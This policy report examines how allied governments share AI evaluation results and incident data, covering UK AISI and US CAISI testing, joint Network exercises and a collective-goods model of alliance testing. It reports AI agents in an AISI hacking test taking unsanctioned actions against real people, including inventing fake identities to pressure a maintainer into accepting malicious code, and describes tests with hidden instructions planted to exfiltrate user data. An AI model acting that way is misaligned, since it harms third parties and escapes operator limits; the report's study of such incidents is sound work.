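# Sharing AI safety evaluations and incident data among allied governments

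## What would governments share, and who holds it?

Allied governments would share what they have learned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The information covers what tests have found about a model and any incidents in which a model caused harm or came close to it. A few companies build these models and people in every allied country use them, but the American and British governments are best placed to examine them before release. The practical question is who else finds out when one government learns that a model is dangerous or has caused an incident.

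An *evaluation result* is what a structured test found about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for triggering alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended systems. A government that received the score without the test conditions could easily misread it.

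A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model before its developer releases it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange in which a minister said that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in this way. The peer who raised the matter said that AISI had found ways around the safety guardrails and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway.

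An *incident report* is a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm, acted without authority or nearly did so. AISI had to write one about its own work after its security team noticed, on 28 July 2026, data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) a hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

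Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the platform where the agent had been active, about the incident and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties and continued investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. In its public account, AISI names no foreign government among those it told first, although both developers are American. Other governments could read the report once AISI posted it on its website.

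A *near miss* is an event that stopped short of being an incident. The US definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near miss "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of that. For example, it would be a near miss if an agent came across a stray password to a company's live systems and an engineer cancelled the password before the agent used it. AISI's case would count as an incident even though the attack failed, because the agents had already acted.

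The same definition of a control incident leaves out cases where an agent obeys a criminal or follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, because NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat acting on instruction as the primary cause of such an incident. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published only weeks later, uses "incident" for attacks on AI systems as well as for misuse and malfunction. Two governments that agreed to exchange incident reports could therefore send each other reports on quite different kinds of events.

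### From testing tools to the model itself

Some of this information can circulate freely, and some could do real damage if it reached the wrong people. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to sort it. The paper examines what the British and American institutes would gain by giving information to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

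Under the procedure, an institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would help the institutes agree on risks and standards, build trust between them, or add to what the others can do. If so, it asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, meaning that it belongs to a company with a commercial reason to protect it. It also asks whether a leak could harm national security or help someone build more capable AI. If both answers are clearly no, the information is a "No Brainer", which the institutes should share by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep from the Network for now but might share bilaterally with a particular ally. Anything still unclear falls into a "Gray Area", where each institute decides case by case according to domestic priorities.

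| Kind of information, roughly from least to most sensitive | Thurnherr's category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, shared testing software, definitions of an incident | No Brainer | Helps other institutes at little risk |
| Detailed testing methods | Gray Area | Techniques for drawing out a dangerous capability would also help someone who wants to misuse it |
| Results on released models, including earlier tests shared after release | Gray Area | Fine detail could damage relations with the developer |
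| Results on models not yet released | High Trust | Commercial rivals or hostile states could profit from a leak |
| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | High Trust | Could show thieves where a company is vulnerable |
| Access to an unreleased model; its weights, training data and algorithms | High Trust | Exposes the product itself |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are among the most sensitive things a government could share, because whoever copies them has the model. Inspect, AISI's testing software, is among the least sensitive, since anyone can download it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes already use it.

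Under this scheme, a finding that a model can write working attack code is High Trust information the week before launch, and the same finding is Gray Area information the week after. An ally would find the warning most useful before launch, while there is still time to patch software or ask the developer for a delay. The scheme therefore keeps the results that are most valuable as warnings out of the Network, and leaves governments to share them bilaterally with allies they trust.

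AISI and CAISI already publish evaluations of released models, ahead of the framework. AISI's public list of its work includes evaluations of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both posted in spring 2026. NIST's publications page lists CAISI assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Allies do not need a secret channel to share summaries like these, but they would still have to ask for the underlying tasks, the transcripts of what the model did, and the methods used to draw out its most harmful behavior.

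The framework fits incident reports least well. Thurnherr had in mind break-ins at AI companies, where a detailed report might help the next thief, and did not classify reports of AI systems misbehaving. AISI's experience in July suggests that these can sometimes be shared much more freely. An account of fake identities and a rejected piece of code reveals little of Anthropic's proprietary information. But a similar event inside a developer's laboratory, involving a model that nobody outside has seen, would probably fail the first test, which would make the report as sensitive as the model.

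Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and says it will need frequent adaptation. Its categories are broad, and results on some topics may be far more sensitive than results on others. The Network could change, and the institutes could come to rely less on friendly relations with companies if legislators gave them power to demand information. Thurnherr did the research on a fellowship in 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026 and that year's dispute over British access to American models. The paper also takes the perspective of the two governments that have the information. A government receiving it, with its own hospitals and power grids to protect, might categorize several rows of the table differently.

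### Who holds the information

Developers hold nearly all of this information first. They have the weights, run the earliest tests, and keep the logs of what agents did. When something goes wrong inside a company and no outsider notices, the government learns of it if the company chooses to report it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend notifying the government as one of ten voluntary practices.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets access to AI models before their release through agreements with five developers, all listed in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anthropic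 and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI later renegotiated those terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

These agreements give the US government a lot of information about AI models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do unrestrained. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were, though, and Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that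 CAISI's testing standards remained unclear.

Since then, part of the American effort has become less public. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, and the government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official helps write the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had been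 asked to report informally to a White House office.

An ally looking for American results may therefore find that the Commerce Department is the wrong place to ask. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's published mandate as leading unclassified evaluations. It lists two international tasks, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards, and neither involves giving results to allies.

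AISI has built its access in much the same way, company by company. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that all include commitments to work with AISI, and the institute added a research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with both the British and the American institutes. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to show it a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, and changing that would take legislation. Such access can be fragile. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, a request it dropped after 17 days.

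British ministers have so far preferred to keep testing voluntary. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister answered that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, after the agent incidents, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Parliament is not fully informed about this testing. When a member asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

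Voluntary access also limits what either institute can pass on. If AISI sent a developer's unreleased results to a third country against the developer's wishes, the developer could stop supplying models, and AISI would have less to share with anyone. Thurnherr counts losing developers' trust among the main risks of sharing. A company that has signed a voluntary agreement therefore has, in effect, some say over what allies learn, even when both governments want to share.

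Most other governments have much less access. About ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. These bodies can test released models and read what AISI and CAISI publish. To learn about unreleased models, they depend largely on developers' goodwill or on what the British and US governments decide to tell them.

### Which states count as allies

Four groupings matter most, and their memberships partly overlap. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The G7 consists of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. NATO is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the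 United Kingdom and the United States.

Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, NATO, the G7 and the Network. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes but was not a founding member of the Network. Germany and Italy are in NATO and the G7, but entered the Network only through the European Union. Singapore, which has led joint testing exercises for the Network, and South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States, belong to none of the other three groups. A classified test result that could reach Australia through Five Eyes channels would need another route to Japan or South Korea.

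## What do allied governments already share?

Allied governments share much more about how to test AI models than about what their own tests find. The Network's ten members compare testing methods and publish what they agree on. Britain and the United States have also exchanged results on unreleased models, although the best-documented cases date from 2024. Governments may share more sensitive material through intelligence channels, where outsiders cannot see it.

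### What the Network's members promised

The US Commerce and State departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine countries and the European Union joined, and the United States became the first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), members chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing.

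Members also promised to share research findings, technical tools and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate, so a member can keep all its results to itself without breaking its promise. The funding pledges at the launch were firmer. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings made with AI.

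The United States did not lead the Network for long. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, noted in a presentation that the Network had no settled chair from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 until July. At a meeting in San Diego that December, members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measuring what advanced AI can do.

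The United States has stayed in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Every member presumably advocates for its own interests. NIST also committed CAISI to high standards of measurement, but does not list warning allies about dangerous models among CAISI's aims.

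In February 2026, members published eight points of agreement. For example, evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions that members had not settled, including what information evaluators should share, though members had promised 15 months earlier to share results.

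UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal that Canada's institute made when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Under the proposal, evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for getting around safeguards. This would help readers judge a published test, but it leaves open whether governments should share the withheld details with each other privately.

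Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in Seoul. It is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It does not cover testing agents, trying to break safeguards, measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, or interpreting results. A government worried about hacking or biological weapons would need all of these, so members have begun with the least sensitive kind of testing. They plan to work on agents next.

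### Three joint testing exercises

The Network's joint exercises are the best public evidence of governments working together on tests. In the first exercise, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used two well-known public tests, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short texts, and some of the questions can't be answered from the text, which shows whether the model invents an answer.

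Both tests were probably too easy to tell leading models apart. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* accepts this limitation because the three institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

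The institutes gave the same mathematics questions to the same model, but Singapore got a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found they had set different limits on how much the model could write while working out its answer. Their software also extracted the final answer from the text differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

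The institutes deliberately prompted the model differently on SQuAD 2.0. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote more detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

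In the second exercise, held in February 2025, members examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) credits Singapore's institute with leading it. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders too.

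The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues report the scores under code letters, so readers cannot tell which model did better. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English and were weakest against jailbreaking.

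The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, to see whether software could replace the human reviewers. Its grades differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, they differed because the grading model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, encountered a difference in copyright law. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that would fail in a country where the poem is still protected could be acceptable in Canada.

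The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest the Network had run. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's private data or money.

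The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, well below the rates members had seen when testing ordinary conversation. The two grading models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on public collections of hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Several other members then helped analyse the transcripts.

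The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the second or third. CAISI continued to attend the Network's meetings and hosted the one in San Diego.

### Why methods come before results

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) says the third exercise mainly aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent testing was still so new that participants first had to understand the problems in the tests themselves.

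An agent takes many steps and uses tools, so evaluators have more choices than when they grade a single answer. They decide how many attempts the agent gets, how much text it may produce, which tools it has and how random its output should be. In the cybersecurity tests, one model solved fewer challenges as the participants made its output more random, while the other model's results barely changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could produce made almost no difference. The test machines also had faults, which the agents encountered on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI warns that the scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

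The meaning of "pass" depended on the test. When a user asked for something harmful, an agent passed by refusing. When the request was innocent and the danger lay in a hidden instruction, Seah and colleagues counted it as a failure if the agent either obeyed that instruction or refused the whole request, because a useful agent should do the innocent task and ignore the hidden instruction. A government that received only the overall pass rate could not tell how many failures involved harm and how many involved excessive caution.

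Governments can send each other test scores today, but they cannot safely combine or rank them until they know that they measured the same thing in the same way. Suppose that in 2024 Singapore had sent London its first mathematics score for Llama, and London had compared it with its own score for another model. A five-point gap caused by different software would have looked like a difference between the models. The same error in a test of hacking ability could lead a government to treat the wrong model as the greater danger.

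The Network's best-practice document partly addresses this by recommending that evaluators grade answers by the same criteria when they compare models. Evaluators may vary the instructions to find the most each model can do, since instructions that work well for one model may work badly for another. The document also recommends that they record each change and its effect.

Agreeing on methods also requires governments to share how they ran their tests. The three institutes found the fault in the mathematics test only because they opened their code and logs to each other, which carried little risk when the subject was school arithmetic. For comparable results on the most serious risks, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, governments would have to trust each other with the questions, the transcripts and the techniques they used to get the model to answer. Canada's institute wants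 evaluators to withhold those details from the public.

### What Britain and the United States have exchanged

Britain and the United States were the first to promise this kind of cooperation. In April 2024, seven months before the Network existed, their technology and commerce ministers signed a memorandum of understanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes their plan to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, as well as technical research. Their institutes would also run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges.

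The British and American institutes kept at least part of their promise. The British institute tested Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute, as IT Pro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reports. This is one of the few publicly known cases of one government giving another its findings on an unreleased frontier model. Both institutes also helped lead the Network's test of Llama, which met their commitment to test a public model. Published accounts of their joint work do not mention any staff exchanges.

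The institutes then tested two models together before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary". Both institutes examined biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Claude they also examined the safeguards. Each used its own tests and compared the new model with several existing ones. They gave the developers their findings before release, then published a summary and a technical report four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

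The American institute tested hacking with 40 public challenges. The British institute used 47, including 32 it had developed privately, and reported results for the "apprentice" level challenges.

| Hacking challenges solved | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 36% |
| Best comparison model | 35% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 36% |
| Best comparison model | 35% | 46% |

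The upgraded Claude did slightly worse than the best existing model on the American challenges and better on the British ones, while o1 did better on the American challenges and worse on the British ones. Chance probably explains some of this disagreement. Claude solved 13 of the American challenges and the best existing model solved 14, and NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The institutes had also chosen different challenges. If only one of them had tested o1, its government would have got a different impression of the model.

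Dividing the work had clear advantages. The British institute could use private challenges that the models were less likely to have seen in training. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the American institute had help on hacking from experts at the NSA and CISA, and on biology from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. The two institutes independently found that testers could routinely get around the versions of Claude's safeguards they examined.

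The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model. It may have given them to the American institute, since the two were working on the same models at the same time, but neither government has said so in its published summaries. The public record does not show whether even the closest allies exchanged these findings, which bear on one of the most serious risks.

AISI and CAISI have continued to work together since. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3 and agreed on a public account of it. But a Chinese company made that model, so the two governments did not have to protect the secrets of an American developer that had given them early access. Britain's early access is less secure than that of the United States. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test.

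Allies outside these arrangements can still learn something from published work on released models. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. A government without early access can use that estimate to judge how soon a closed model's current capabilities will be available in an open model that anyone can download.

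### Warnings through the Five Eyes

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint statement on AI and hacking. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was preparing for, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged company leaders to install security updates faster, replace systems that no longer get updates, restrict access, and rehearse their response to a breach.

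The statement advises companies but includes no evaluation results, names no model and does not describe the evidence behind its forecast. The agencies called their sharing of information on cyber threats "critical to our collective security", and the five governments very likely discussed their reasons before signing the same forecast. But they could have done that without exchanging detailed test results. The NSA's head of cybersecurity signed the statement, and the NSA's director chooses which models undergo the classified American assessment. The NSA could pass those findings to its four partners without anyone outside the group knowing.

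Britain and Canada have said more openly that they want to use these channels for AI. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a May 2024 partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, but will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

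The Cabinet Office did not say what counts as sensitive reporting. It could include results on unreleased models, accounts of incidents, or intelligence about how criminals and hostile states use AI. Using an existing secure channel means Britain and Canada don't need to build one, but it does not help Network members outside the Five Eyes.

Less is publicly known about the sharing of incident data than about the sharing of any other kind of information. The Network's launch priorities do not mention incidents. UK AISI publicly reported its own agents' misconduct in August 2026, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped it tighten security afterwards. The centre signed the Five Eyes statement for Britain, so it could have briefed its partners, but neither the centre nor AISI has said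 whether it did.

### What the public record confirms

In the table below, "not public" means that governments may have exchanged the information without saying so.

| Kind of information | Forum | Evidence of actual exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods, code and translated tasks | The Network | Strong. Members ran three joint exercises, and the three institutes in the first one exchanged code and logs. |
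| Results on released models | Publication; US–UK joint work | Strong. AISI and CAISI publish results and assessed Kimi K3 together. |
| Results of members' own domestic evaluations | The Network | Members promised to share them "as appropriate". Any private exchange is not public. |
| Results on unreleased models | US–UK | Britain shared its results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two institutes tested its upgrade and o1 together. The full extent of exchange since 2024 is not public. |
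| British biology findings on the upgraded Claude and o1 | US–UK | Not public. |
| Access to unreleased models | Each institute's own agreements with developers | The agreements do not give other governments access. Kelly reported in September 2026 that AISI would lose access to new models. |
| Information on cyber threats | Five Eyes | The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say that they share it. The content is not public. |
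| Sensitive reporting on frontier AI | UK–Canada, through Five Eyes channels | Promised in October 2026. Any exchange is not public. |
| Incident reports | Publication | AISI published its own report in August 2026. Any private exchange with allies is not public. |
| Staff | US–UK; UK–Canada | Both pairs of governments agreed to explore exchanges. Whether any took place is not public. |

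## What does the theory of collective goods predict?

On the public record, governments share testing methods freely but rarely share results on unreleased models. The theory of collective goods, which economists have applied to alliances since the 1960s, predicts how much each member of a group will contribute to something they can all use. It predicts that allies will together do too little testing and that the largest will do most of it. Secrecy creates a different problem, because governments that can withhold their results may share too little.

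### Two properties of a test result

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, as with food, and *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it. Private goods are both, and public goods are neither. Club goods, such as subscription television channels, are excludable but not rival.

Evaluation results are non-rival, because Canada can read a British finding without reducing its value to Britain. Whether they are excludable depends on how the government shares them. A report is a public good if it is on AISI's website, but a club good if it is on a classified network. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, users in every country are safer, even if their governments never heard of the flaw. But an ally that wants to patch its own hospital computers before the release still needs the warning.

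Writers on AI have mostly treated safety as a public good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that it may be underfunded for that reason, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an incentive to free-ride on other people's investment in safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues are more careful in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), asking whether the framework helps at all and comparing AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

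### Why allies stop too early

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that self-interest could explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence in the 1960s than its NATO allies did. Some Americans attributed the difference to their country's superior morals.

In their model, an ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds, but the other allies get part of the benefit. Each ally adds forces until its own marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to it) falls to the marginal cost (what that unit costs). The alliance as a whole would do better to continue until its members' combined marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. The total is therefore too small whenever other members would still value additional forces.

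The model also predicts that a country that values defence more, perhaps because it is larger or closer to the enemy, will be willing to keep buying it after its allies have stopped. Its forces protect the allies for free, so the allies spend less themselves.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But size was only part of the explanation, because Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States.

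The theory has an exception for all-out war, when a country may treat its allies' help as a reason to build an even stronger defence, without cutting its own spending. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. Allies that saw frontier AI as a similar emergency might not cut back their own testing either.

### A worked example

Suppose two allies test the same frontier model and share everything they find. The larger ally supplies t1 units of testing and the smaller supplies t2, so the total is T = t1 + t2. Each unit costs 1. The findings are worth 6 ln(1 + T) to the larger ally and 3 ln(1 + T) to the smaller, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of testing is therefore worth less than the one before.

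Each unit costs 1. The larger ally's marginal benefit, 6/(1 + T), falls to 1 when T = 5, and the smaller ally's, 3/(1 + T), falls to 1 when T = 2. The smaller ally would buy two units if it were alone. But once the larger ally has supplied five, a sixth is worth only 0.5 to the smaller ally, so it supplies nothing. Without an agreement, T = 5, all from the larger ally.

The best total for the two allies together depends on the sum of their marginal benefits, 9/(1 + T). This sum falls to 1 when T = 8, so the allies stop three units short of the best total.

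A contribution of exactly zero is an extreme result. Varian explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that it follows from payoffs like these, in which a country's wealth doesn't affect how much of the good it wants. In the fuller version of Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the smaller ally saves money because of its partner and spends some of that money on defence, so it usually contributes something, though less than its proportional share.

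The larger ally could try to get the missing three units by threatening to withhold its results. It promises to hold its own effort at five and to share the results only if the smaller ally supplies three. If the smaller ally refuses, it must test alone, for a payoff of 3 ln 3 − 2 = 1.30. If it accepts, its payoff is 3 ln 9 − 3 = 3.59, so it accepts and the allies reach T = 8.

| Arrangement | Larger ally's effort | Smaller ally's effort | Larger ally's payoff | Smaller ally's payoff | Sum of payoffs |
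|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything, no agreement | 5 | 0 | 5.75 | 5.38 | 11.13 |
| Share only if the smaller ally supplies 3; larger ally stays at 5 | 5 | 3 | 8.18 | 3.59 | 11.78 |
| Same demand, but the larger ally then cuts back | 2 | 3 | 8.75 | 2.38 | 11.13 |
| Split the cost of units 6 to 8 two to one | 7 | 1 | 6.18 | 5.59 | 11.78 |
| Share nothing | 5 | 2 | 5.75 | 1.30 | 7.05 |

(Payoffs are rounded. In the fourth row, "effort" means units paid for, whoever does the testing.)

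This deal works only if the larger ally keeps its promise. Once the smaller ally has supplied three units, the larger ally needs just two more to reach the five it wants for itself. Cutting back raises its payoff from 8.18 to 8.75, and total testing falls back to five. The smaller ally would still accept, because a payoff of 2.38 is better than 1.30. The threat would then have shifted some of the testing to the smaller ally without increasing the total. To reach the optimum, an agreement has to fix the larger ally's effort as well as the smaller ally's.

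Olson and Zeckhauser recommended sharing the marginal cost instead. Suppose the larger ally pays for the first five units, and then pays 2/3 of the cost of each further unit while the smaller ally pays 1/3. Both want to stop at T = 8, and both are better off than without an agreement. Under the threat, by contrast, the smaller ally is worse off than when it was free-riding.

NATO paid for its common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages. In 1960 the United States accounted for about 74% of the military spending of the 14 members but paid 37% of these shared costs. Cost sharing was probably not the only reason the US share was lower. The facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave those countries their own reason to pay.

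Who does the testing also depends on each ally's costs and on who decides first. Varian shows that the ally with the highest benefit relative to its cost may do all the work, even when another ally could do it more cheaply. For example, a small country with an excellent biology laboratory might leave biological testing to a larger ally that is worse at it.

The order of decisions matters because an ally can gain by publicly committing to do nothing. If the larger ally in our example did so, the smaller one would supply two units of testing. The larger ally would then get 6 ln 3 = 6.59 without testing, more than the 5.75 it gets by testing, and total testing would fall from five units to two. But the smaller ally would have to believe that the larger one would not change its mind, which is hard when the larger one has the most to lose from poor testing. The larger ally might convince it by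 disbanding a testing team.

### When governments can keep results secret

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that allies could seldom threaten to exclude one another. A treaty usually binds a country to defend its allies whatever they spend, and the country is worse off if one of them falls to a common enemy. Secrets are easier to withhold than defense. The United States cannot easily leave Belgium out of nuclear deterrence while defending Germany and France, but it can leave Belgium off a distribution list. Withholding a warning can still hurt the country that withholds it, since attackers who break into an unwarned ally's networks may be able to reach other countries from there.

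Shared secrets are therefore closer to the club goods that Buchanan described in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). One of his examples was the swimming pool, which richer families own and poorer ones share. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded. The club should stop admitting members when the added crowding would outweigh the savings to existing members. Reading a secret does not use it up, but each new reader increases the risk of a leak, which corresponds to crowding.

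Excluding allies from shared findings can stop free-riding, but it creates a risk that governments will withhold findings their allies need. In the worked example, free-riding leaves the two allies 0.65 below the optimum. If the larger ally shares nothing, they fall 4.73 below it, about seven times as far. The smaller ally then runs two units of testing that largely repeat its partner's work, and still knows less than it would have learned from its partner without testing at all. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen, but withholding a finding generally wastes most of its value because sharing it takes almost no resources.

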